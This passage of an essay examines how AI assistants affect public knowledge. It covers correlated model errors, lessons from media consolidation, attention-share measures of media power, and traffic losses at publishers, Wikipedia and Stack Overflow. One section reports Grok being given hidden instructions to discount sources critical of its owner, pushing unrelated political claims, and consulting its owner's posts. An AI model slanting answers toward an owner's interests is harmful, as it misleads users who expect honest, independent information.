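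The chance that every source is wrong also limits the gain from combining them, because neither voting nor choosing among the answers can produce a right answer that no source gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this chance for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. The estimate is based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent.

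Chen also proves that correlations between pairs don't determine this rate. If three assistants are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never. So a study that reports only how similar two assistants are doesn't show how often a user who consults several will find no right answer.

### When a second source adds nothing

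Many people check a claim by looking for someone else who agrees with it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains when this works, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are, even though each is as reliable as the guru.

Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose that X and Y both assert a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence is the product of two ratios:

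[P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)]

If Y is a blind follower, Y always agrees with X, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 40 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

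Suppose a user is 50 percent confident that a claim is true and asks two assistants that are each right 80 percent of the time. If the first answers "yes", her confidence should rise to 80 percent. If the second also answers "yes", her confidence should rise to 94 percent if its errors are independent, but stay at 80 percent if it is a copy of the first. If the two repeat a single answer 60 percent of the time, the second "yes" multiplies her odds by 0.92/0.68, or about 1.35, and her confidence should rise to only 84 percent. A user who takes these two assistants to be independent will then be 94 percent sure of answers that are right 84 percent of the time.

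She will also catch fewer mistakes. When the first assistant is wrong, an independent second assistant gives a different answer 80 percent of the time, but the partial copy gives one only 32 percent of the time.

Goldman describes two ways in which Y's agreement with X can add evidence. Y may have reached the belief by a separate route, as when two people witness the same event or run different experiments. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for flaws in them and found none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice could assume independence unless she had evidence against it. Goldman replied that this is unsafe because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. It is even less safe for assistants, which learn from much of the same web text and may read the same page while composing a reply. Products from different companies can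 also be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Assistants do not simply copy one another, however, and their agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well a second model's agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a very small model's answers to general-knowledge questions, agreement from another small model scored 0.61 and agreement from a much stronger one scored 0.82. These are small, open models, but the result suggests that users should check a weak assistant's answers against a stronger one's instead of simply asking more assistants.

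Users respond to agreement between AI tools. *The Decision to Verify* found that people who visited more AI sources were more likely to accept a chatbot's answer when it was right, and attributes this partly to confirmation from another AI model. Relying on such confirmation is sensible if the second model would have contradicted a wrong answer, but when both models make the same mistake, it makes users more confident in that mistake.

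### Three laboratories and three assistants

Roger Koppl's experiment on forensic laboratories seems to offer a remedy. Having three senders of reports instead of one cut the error rate by two-thirds. Koppl wanted to explain why laboratories so often mislead courts. According to research Goldman cites, mistaken and fraudulent expert evidence is a major cause of wrongful convictions. Goldman also mentions one scientist who falsified results for 15 years. Koppl analysed the problem as a game in which a sender, such as a laboratory, searches for a message and delivers it to a receiver, such as a jury.

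If three laboratories each err 12 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs about 4 percent of the time, even if no laboratory changes its behaviour. But Koppl had predicted that laboratories would behave differently, because competition makes a false report less rewarding. Goldman adds that it may be best for each laboratory not to know what the others have reported, so that they can't collude.

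Someone who asks three assistants the same question gets little of the benefit of consulting competing, independent sources. The companies don't know that she is comparing their answers, so she gives them no new reason to be accurate. The assistants share much of their training text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output, so their answers are not independent. If each assistant is wrong 12 percent of the time, and the three repeat one answer 60 percent of the time and answer independently otherwise, the majority is wrong 8.8 percent of the time, about a quarter less often than a single assistant.

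Public audits come closer to Koppl's arrangement, because companies know that someone is comparing their products and will publish the results. Competition for users is less reliable, since it could reward flattery, just as prosecutors who want a match can reward a false report. The evidence is mildly encouraging, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

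When Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models questions about Colombian law, the majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model was right 90.5 percent of the time. They conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for a lawyer who knows which model is best. But the average model was right only about 75 percent of the time, so someone who would otherwise have picked one at random gains almost ten percentage points by polling all of them. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

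At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but recognizing the right answer is difficult. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model to trust on each question, and none recovered more than about a tenth of the possible gain. People may not do much better. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies advice from several AIs at once, cites research in which people preferred to pick the opinion they found best but rarely beat a simple average. It also warns that a majority can pressure people to conform.

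Comparing assistants is more useful as a warning of error. All 15 models got the same 95 Colombian questions right and another five wrong, so when they all gave the same answer, it was right at least 95 percent of the time. Those were presumably the easier questions, and someone with a question about a lease is unlikely to consult 15 assistants. But if even two assistants disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong and can look up the law or suspend judgment.

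Her own opinion is another source, and it is likely to be more independent of the assistant's if she forms it before she asks. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining a person's judgment with an AI's, formed separately, is more accurate than letting the AI advise the person. The advantage can disappear when the AI is much the better judge, because the benefit of following it then outweighs the harm from its occasional errors. Someone who knows nothing about a question has no opinion worth combining, so she does better to find a source that reached its answer by a different route, such as the county's page on registration deadlines.

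## The comparison with media consolidation

Governments have long tried to preserve independent sources of news by limiting how many newspapers and broadcasters one company can own. The argument for these limits is that when a few companies own many outlets, fewer people decide independently what to report. Errors and omissions are then more likely to go uncorrected, and each remaining owner gains power over what the public believes. The same argument seems to apply to AI assistants, since a handful of companies run the most popular ones, though research on radio, newspapers and television has not supported every step of it.

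### Counting the owners

The journalist Ben Bagdikian did much to popularise the worry. According to FAIR's *Media Monopoly Revisited*, he wrote in 1983 that the heads of 50 corporations controlled more than half of the information and ideas that reached Americans. By 2004, in *The New Media Monopoly*, he counted five. Jack Shafer objected in Slate that Bagdikian had shifted his focus from newspapers to entertainment companies. Only one of the five, News Corporation, published many newspapers, and it owned just one in the United States.

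The standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, gives a very different result. It adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Prat's *Media Power* (2015) cites scores of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, at a time when the Justice Department called any market under 1,500 unconcentrated.

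These national scores say little about the choice that any one person has. A country with a hundred towns, each with its own separately owned newspaper of the same size, would score only 100, although no reader could choose between papers. Local radio markets in the United States averaged 2,096 in 1997, according to Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*

### One owner, more variety

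In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner explained why fewer owners might offer more variety. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, illustrate his point with a radio market where three-quarters of listeners like country music and a quarter like talk. If two rival stations both play country, each gets 37.5 percent of the audience. Either would drop to 25 percent by switching to talk, so neither does, and the talk listeners get nothing. A company that owned both stations would have no reason to compete with itself, so it could play country on one and talk on the other and reach everybody.

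The company could also close one of the stations to save money. Berry and Waldfogel show that either result is possible in theory, then use the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 to see what happened in practice. Before the Act, one company could own at most three or four stations in a local market. The Act raised that limit to between five and eight, depending on the size of the market, and removed the national limit of 20 AM and 20 FM stations. The table gives the average changes in 243 markets between 1993 and 1997. A format is a type of programming, such as country or classical.

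| Stations available in 1993 | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The largest markets lost the most owners and gained the fewest stations, but they gained the most formats. In Berry and Waldfogel's main estimate, losing one owner added about 0.15 formats, so losing nine added one or two. This effect disappeared when they allowed for trends that had begun before the Act, and one simpler estimate had the opposite sign. The safer conclusion is that consolidation did not noticeably reduce the number of formats.

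Formats can also be very similar. Of the 30 most played songs on "rock" stations, 14 were among the top 30 on "alternative" stations too. Companies with several stations in one city often chose similar formats, possibly to leave no gap for a new competitor.

George (2001), in *What's Fit To Print*, found a similar pattern in newspapers. She used the job titles of reporters and editors in 207 American markets to count the subjects newspapers covered in 1993 and 1999. Losing one owner added about four subjects to a market's coverage, or about one when she grouped similar subjects. The difference suggests that part of the gain came from more specific job titles. The European Journalism Observatory objects that the 2007 published version of her study leaves out diversity of opinion, which may suffer most when an owner's interests are at stake.

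For a veritist, these studies bear on power more than on reliability. In Steiner's scheme, it looks wasteful for two rival newspapers to cover the same trial, but each can catch the other's mistakes. If one company buys both and moves the second court reporter to the schools beat, readers can learn about more subjects but lose a check on the trial coverage. A count of formats or subjects would show the added subject but not the lost check.

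### What new owners did to local television

Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large American owner of local television stations, bought 14 more in September 2017. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, compared news transcripts from these stations before and after the sale with transcripts from other stations in the same cities. The stations Sinclair bought increased national politics' share of airtime by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, mostly by cutting coverage of local politics.

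The stations' language also moved to the right, by about one standard deviation of the differences among stations. Martin and McCrain measured this slant by comparing phrases in the broadcasts with phrases typical of each party in Congress. Cost probably explains much of the shift to national politics, because one studio can supply a national story to every station, while covering each city council takes a separate reporter.

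A later study of three owners, *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026), suggests that the direction of the change depends on the buyer. It found that Sinclair reduced mentions of local places by about 10 percent, Nexstar increased them by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference. Consolidation let each company make choices about coverage for roughly a hundred stations.

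The researchers detected no fall in Sinclair's news audience in response to these choices and could rule out one of more than about 3 percent. They also found no detectable effect on whether people could identify their own member of the House of Representatives, which is close to what a veritist wants to know.

This is probably because federal rules generally stop a company from owning more than one of the top four stations in a market, so most viewers in an affected city were still watching a station that hadn't changed hands. Television news still mattered, since people knew more about representatives whom their local stations covered more, and purchases of stations with a larger share of the local audience had larger effects on knowledge. Viewers seem to have been protected by having rival stations available to them, however many owners there were nationally.

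### The market in ideas

Many people expect competition to sort true reports from false ones without any such rules. Goldman asks whether a free market in ideas favours truth, and distinguishes two readings of the phrase. The economic reading is that the government should stay out of the market for speech, and the best ideas will win as the best products do. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had this in mind when he described the test of truth as a thought's power to win acceptance "in the competition of the Market". The figurative reading is that the "market" is a wide-open debate, which may require more government intervention, such as a rule that television channels must give free airtime to all positions. Goldman doesn't answer the question in his 1999 article, but leaves it to his book.

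The evidence from broadcasting gives little support to the economic reading. Markets reward truth only if people want it, can recognise it, and leave sources that don't supply it. Sinclair and Nexstar changed their coverage in opposite directions, and few viewers switched in response to either change. Those changes were in which subjects the stations covered, and viewers might be quicker to leave over falsehoods, if they could spot them. The figurative reading depends less on what audiences demand, but it requires somebody to decide which positions deserve a hearing.

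### Prat's measure of media power

*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, written by Columbia University economist Andrea Prat for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses a simple model to explain why the number of owners matters for power. In the model, a politician wants to suppress a damaging story. If a newspaper would earn $1 million by being the only one to print it, silence costs the politician at least $1 million per newspaper, so two newspapers are much cheaper to silence than ten.

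Prat also reports that heads of government stay in office for over ten years on average in countries where the top five newspapers have more than 75 percent of the audience, and around five years elsewhere. That correlation is weak evidence for the model, since long-serving rulers can also cause concentration by helping their friends buy newspapers.

To measure power, Prat starts with each voter and asks how she divides her attention among sources of political news:

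attention share of source s = (1/N) × the sum, over all N voters i, of h(i,s)/H(i)

Here h(i,s) is the time voter i spends on source s, and H(i) is the time she spends on all such sources. In Prat's example, two television channels each have ten million viewers in a country of 20 million. The first channel's viewers use nothing else. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources. The channels have identical ratings, but the first has an attention share of 50 percent and the second has 18.75 percent.

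Prat defines media power as the ability to get voters to choose a candidate they would have rejected after unbiased reporting. Suppose that each voter remembers one report and votes accordingly, and that a share f of honest reports favours the worse candidate. An owner with attention share a reports only in that candidate's favour. The candidate then gets a + (1 − a)f of the vote, which reaches one half when f = (0.5 − a)/(1 − a). With honest reporting, the candidate would have lost by a margin of 1 − 2f, which works out to

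largest margin the owner can overturn = a/(1 − a)

Prat calculated that News Corp, the most powerful American media company in 2012, could overturn a margin of 22 percentage points, which corresponds to an attention share of about 18 percent. This is an upper limit because it assumes that voters believe whatever they read or watch and that nobody leaves a biased source. When Prat used evidence on how Fox News had affected votes, and treated 91 percent of voters as immune, he put News Corp's chance of being able to swing a presidential election at 9 percent.

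### Attention shares for assistants

By this measure, assistants have little power over elections so far. The Reuters Institute found that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, and the Pew Research Center found that about 9 percent of American adults get news from them often or sometimes. If those 10 percent give chatbots a quarter of their attention to news (a guess), and one company gets half of that, the company's attention share is 1.25 percent and it could overturn a margin of at most about 1.3 points. If the same users relied on that company's assistant for all their news, its share would be 10 percent and the margin about 11 points. An assistant's power therefore depends as much on how many other news sources its users have as on how many people use it.

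An accurate calculation would need a record of everything a representative sample of people read, watch and ask about politics. Surveys can't easily supply this, because people may not remember that an AI summary answered their search. *Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026) cites a Pew study of 68,879 Google searches. Of these, 18 percent produced an AI summary, and users clicked a link in the summary in only 1 percent of visits to those pages. A newspaper whose report supplied the answer would usually record no visit.

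It is also unclear whose power the calculation should measure. If ChatGPT summarises a BBC report, the BBC decided what to investigate and OpenAI's system selected what to pass on. For a similar reason, Prat urges extreme caution about comparing attention to Facebook with attention to newspapers. One solution would be to calculate two sets of shares, one for the companies that select information and one for the outlets that report it.

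Even identifying the owner can be difficult. One company may run the app, another the model and a third the computers. Under an agreement revised in April 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Dragomir sorts the missing data by how easily regulators can get it. Regulators can already see which sources an assistant cites and which publishers it has deals with. They can see only part of the companies' dependence on one another, and almost nothing of the full training data or the internal decisions about how a model should answer.

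A veritist cares about more than elections. No one has calculated attention shares for questions about sprained ankles or tenancy law, for which an assistant may be the only source someone consults.

### How far the comparison holds

The market for assistants is more concentrated than American radio or newspapers ever were nationally. ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in mid-2026, according to Ground News, while estimates of web traffic gave Gemini about 27 percent and Claude about 8. ChatGPT's and Gemini's shares alone add more than 3,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But in most countries, anyone with one assistant can open another within a minute, while a newspaper reader in a town with one paper has no alternative. Assistants are therefore more like rival stations in one city than a chain of local monopolies, although they learned from much of the same text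 and make some of the same errors.

Steiner's argument for single ownership hardly applies to AI assistants. A radio station that plays country can't broadcast talk at the same time, but an assistant can answer one person about football and another about a county election. Competing companies therefore don't have to leave any subject uncovered to reach the largest audience. They may still neglect small audiences when they decide what to test and improve, as the low scores on questions about Nigeria suggest, but a single company would have the same incentive to do so.

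Assistants can draw on more outlets than any newspaper does, but it isn't clear that they spread attention widely. Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 invented news questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated concentration indices from their results and found that references to news brands in the answers were far more concentrated than Britons' online news use, television viewing or newspaper circulation in 2017.

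Nielsen warns that the comparison is rough, because the older online figures mostly track what real users did, while the new ones come from prompts. The tools also favoured different outlets. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. Someone who used several tools would therefore see a wider range of outlets than the index for any one tool suggests.

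One advantage of AI assistants over newspapers is that a user who doubts an answer can ask for the best opposing argument or the original document. But the reply comes from the same assistant, so it adds an independent check only if it leads the user to evidence they can examine themselves.

Tailoring makes errors harder for outsiders to catch. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so a rival can quote it and point out any mistakes. When an AI assistant gives each user a different private answer, the errors may be less uniform, but critics can't see them unless users share the answers.

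### When owners and governments change the answers

Elon Musk's company xAI has supplied the clearest examples of an owner's influence. In February 2025, users discovered that its chatbot, Grok, had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the instructions. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and the company apologised. Users also noticed that the next version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects.

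Sinclair had to work through managers and journalists, and some experienced news anchors resigned rather than go along. A few lines of instructions changed Grok's answers for everybody at once, without going through a newsroom. But outsiders noticed quickly, because the answers were bizarre and many appeared publicly on X. After the incident in May, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, which lets people check them for interference but doesn't reveal changes made in training.

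A subtler owner might keep users' trust, as Velez and colleagues did with their secretly biased chatbot. But the subject it was biased on seldom came up in that experiment, so an owner who wanted to shift votes on one issue would probably shift fewer with a hidden slant than one would expect from the number of users. An owner who slanted answers about a product or a medicine would reach people when they asked about it.

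Governments can go further because they can bind every company at once. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and has barred content that incites people to subvert state power. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Refusals like this reduce an assistant's power. Censorship may also reduce reliability. Chinese chatbots often failed NewsGuard's 2026 test on false claims about China, but that result alone doesn't show whether the cause was censorship or ordinary weakness. To find out, researchers would have to test the same chatbots on equally obscure false claims about other countries.

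As with local television, an assistant's bias does the most damage when its users have no access to a rival. Users in most countries can compare a Chinese assistant's answer with an American one's, but users in mainland China mostly can't, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their assistants there.

### Ownership limits, balance and a duty of truth

American rules cap a television owner's national reach at 39 percent of the audience and limit what it can own in each city. A similar cap on an assistant's users would be a poor way to reduce errors, because it could force people to leave a more accurate source for a less accurate one. Making it easy to switch would be more useful, for example by letting people choose which assistant their phone or browser opens.

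Prat recommends a separate review of media mergers based on attention shares, because ordinary competition law deals mainly with prices. In 2017, the European Commission saw no threat to competition when 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. The British competition authority compared shares of attention and found that Sky had about 6 percent and News Corp, which Rupert Murdoch's family controlled along with Fox, had about 3 percent. It recommended blocking the deal unless Fox gave up Sky News. The same review could cover an AI company that wanted to buy a broadcaster, but it wouldn't apply to one that became dominant just by attracting users.

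The figurative reading of the market in ideas implies a duty of balance. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. Assistants could do this more easily than broadcasters, since presenting another side takes a paragraph instead of airtime. Balanced answers would help users understand a disagreement over whether to raise a tax. But if the question is whether a bombing took place, giving both sides equal weight would leave users less confident in the truth than a plain answer would.

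Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose regulating accuracy directly. They worry less about obvious inventions than about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications or missing uncertainty, which could degrade shared knowledge as they accumulate. They find that European law imposes few duties to tell the truth, most of which bind particular professions or state institutions. They identify a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions as the most promising precedent. They want companies to have a legal duty to minimise careless speech, to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes, and to draw on a wide and representative range of sources.

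This remedy fits veritism better than the others because it aims at true answers rather than at the number of owners or the range of opinions. The requirement to use varied sources could also reduce omissions and shared errors, which a rule about average accuracy would miss. Wachter and colleagues are less convincing when they stress that models produce true statements only incidentally, since a veritist need not mind this in a model any more than in a thermometer.

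Enforcement is the harder problem. If companies had to pay for every error, they would probably make their assistants decline more questions, much as the old British libel law kept true stories out of newspapers. This risk would be smaller if companies instead had to test accuracy on the questions people really ask, publish the results, and correct known errors within a fixed time.

Somebody would also have to decide what counts as true, and a democratic consensus can be false as easily as any other. The danger is greater where the government wants people to believe something false. One article of China's rules for AI services already requires companies both to make their output more accurate and reliable and to uphold core socialist values. A duty of truth is therefore safest where independent courts apply it and where journalists and researchers can publish evidence that the official answer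 is wrong.

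## Whether assistants weaken the sources they draw on

Journalists can publish evidence that an official answer is wrong only if somebody pays for their work. Goldman discussed this in *The Social Epistemology of Blogging* (2008), when blogs seemed likely to displace newspapers. The American judge Richard Posner had argued that blogs corrected errors better than the press did, because so many readers could add what they knew and corrections spread almost instantly. But he also pointed out that bloggers copied the news "without picking up any of the tab", and that newspapers might eventually be unable to afford the reporting that blogs relied on. Goldman concluded that blogs and the press should not be compared as if they were independent, since the press deserves part of the credit for the blogs' corrections.

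In a radio interview with Alan Saunders, Goldman said that blogs worried him only to the extent that they might replace the conventional media. The philosopher David Coady replied that blogs and the conventional media depend on each other. According to *Response to David Coady's "An Epistemic Defence of the Blogosphere"* (2014), he argued that reporters often use blogs as sources because bloggers examine public documents more closely than reporters do.

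Assistants depend on reporting, encyclopedias and forums that other people write or pay for. An assistant could be more accurate than any of these sources today and still leave people with fewer true answers in ten years. That would happen only if it drew readers away from the sources, the sources published less as a result, and the shortage made later answers worse. Researchers have mostly measured the loss of readers.

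### Visits to publishers

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of searches differed. Sixty percent of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, compared with 8 percent of searches of one or two words, and someone who asks a question may need only one fact. Pew also identified which searches produced summaries by rerunning them in April, so some pages may have looked different in March.

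Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the gap remained after they controlled for differences between users and for the length and form of each search. They add that observational data like theirs can't show that the summaries caused the gap.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when it didn't, so the summary reduced clicks by 38 percent. Summaries appeared on about 42 percent of searches, so publishers lost about one visit for every ten searches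 overall. People didn't make up for this by searching more.

All participants used Chrome on desktop computers, and people may behave differently on their phones. But within the experiment, random assignment rules out other explanations for the gap. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomised experiment that also found a fall of about 40 percent.

Readers can learn something true from a summary, such as the right date, without visiting the source. Agarwal and Sen's participants found information no easier to get with summaries than without them, but nobody tested what they had learned. Visits matter to a veritist mainly because they fund future reporting.

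Publishers' overall losses are harder to estimate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which visits from Google search fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. AI summaries are only one possible cause. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that visits to news sites fell after Google introduced summaries in May 2024, but that August Google also changed how it ranks pages.

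Zhao and Berman also looked for effects on the supply of news. They found no cut in hiring for editorial jobs relative to other jobs at the same publishers, and the editorial share of new job advertisements rose. This is some of the only direct evidence on whether publishers are producing less, and it is reassuring but limited. The study concentrates on the period before May 2024, when publishers still got about as many visits from search as before. A publisher that loses income may also take years to close a newsroom.

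### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8 percent lower from March through August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that this figure came from a revised method of detecting bots, some of which had been counted as people. The Foundation blamed the decline on social platforms as well as AI search.

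Page views have misled people before. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* examined an apparent fall in views that began as early as 2010 in some countries. It warned that the counts left out Wikipedia's mobile site, so readers who switched from computers to phones would have appeared to stop reading Wikipedia.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate the effect of Google's summaries. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. So the researchers compared search-engine visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by 5.5 percent relative to the German ones and 4.8 percent relative to the French ones, or about 100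 million visits a month.

Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole fall came from American readers, they made about 13 percent fewer visits. Something else may have affected the English edition at the same time, and the result would no longer be statistically significant if other causes had shifted that edition, relative to the German or French one, by much more than a third of the largest change seen before May 2024. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5 percent, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the language used for comparison.

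The Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. But Wikipedia has been losing editors for most of its history. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) found that edits peaked around 2007. They calculate that by mid-2025, edits to articles had fallen by 55 percent and the number of people making them by 69 percent. AI assistants can't explain this decline because it began 15 years before ChatGPT.

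Reeves and colleagues also looked for a change after ChatGPT's release and found no lasting effect on the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy. But they compared activity on those pages with edits to articles, so they would have missed a fall that affected both equally. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles. Those articles may also have lost edits, but the evidence was inconclusive. So there is fairly good evidence that Wikipedia has lost readers because of AI, but so far little evidence that it has lost editors.

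### Questions that people stopped asking in public

The clearest loss of contributions is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs report in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. Posts fell by an average of 15.6 percent relative to four similar platforms where ChatGPT was a less useful substitute. In the version they published in 2024, they estimated this relative fall at 25 percent.

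Other things may have contributed. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) mentions tensions in the community, including anger at the site's partnership with OpenAI. But that partnership dates from 2024, so it can't explain the fall in the first six months.

Whether the loss matters depends on which questions disappeared. The public would have lost little if programmers had only stopped asking what the site had already answered. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorted the questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before the release of generative AI to about 7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from about 13 to 58 percent. The number of advanced questions still fell if the total dropped by more than about 77 percent.

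This hasn't happened everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied communities whose questions a model can answer directly, and ruled out a fall in help-seeking of more than 3.4 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research finding that Google's summaries increased commenting in Reddit communities, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit. People may also go to Reddit for company or to hear about personal experience, which a programmer fixing a script doesn't need.

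### Knowledge collapse

In 2024, Andrew Peterson proposed a model of knowledge collapse, his term for a progressive, long-run narrowing of the information available to people. The process starts because language models tend to give common answers more often than rare ones. Their answers are also easier to get than those from a library or an experiment, so more people settle for them. Those people come across rare knowledge less often and may underrate what they are missing, which gives them even less reason to seek it out. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes how this becomes a loop, as people's writing comes to reflect the models' answers and developers train new models on that writing.

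In Peterson's main simulation, making AI-generated content 20 percent cheaper than the alternative left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. That figure depends on his assumptions about how much AI leaves out and how people judge the value of rare knowledge. Wright and colleagues found that most models' claims had become more diverse since late 2022, so one prediction has not come true so far. But their study measured what models write, and Peterson is also concerned with what people look for.

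*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a related model that puts more weight on effort. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI system gives her the diagnosis, the patient still benefits, but she adds nothing to that knowledge. When enough doctors rely on AI this way, general medical knowledge deteriorates, and the AI becomes less reliable because it learns from that knowledge.

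In the model, the collapse happens only if people cut their own effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. This seems to have happened on Stack Overflow. A programmer who posts a question there gets an answer that anyone can later find, whereas a private conversation with an assistant leaves nothing for others to read. On Reddit, people seem to have kept contributing. The model is therefore most worrying for knowledge that people share only as a side effect of getting help.

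### Training on model output

Assistants could also get worse because their developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. They lost rare material first, and later models produced a narrow range of increasingly strange text.

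Suppose, for example, that one of 1,000 sentences about a drug mentions a rare side effect. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the side effect, in which case a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn about it. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's 1,000 sentences, the chance of losing the side effect rises to 99.9 percent over enough generations, even though no model makes a false statement about it.

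Keeping the human text changes the result. When Shumailov and colleagues retained 10 percent of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that errors stay limited if developers add model output to the existing data instead of replacing it. The mathematics is easiest to see for a model that only estimates an average. Let s be the expected squared error from one batch of data. After k generations, the expected squared error is

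k × s if each batch replaces the last

s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) if developers keep every batch

Each new batch is a smaller share of the accumulated data, so its errors matter less. After ten generations the error is 10s in the first case and about 1.55s in the second, where it never exceeds about 1.65s.

Dohmatob and colleagues reached a less optimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), proving that even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving with more training data. The two results are compatible, because a model's error can stay limited without continuing to fall. Both come from models far simpler than an assistant, and developers filter their training text, which can remove much of the worst output.

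Developers still need to know which text was written by people. English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block text written by language models, which should help. But *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about them herself. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't flag the article, although the list came from the model. Assistants that search the web can also retrieve such articles and repeat their own earlier answers without retraining.

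### Paying the sources

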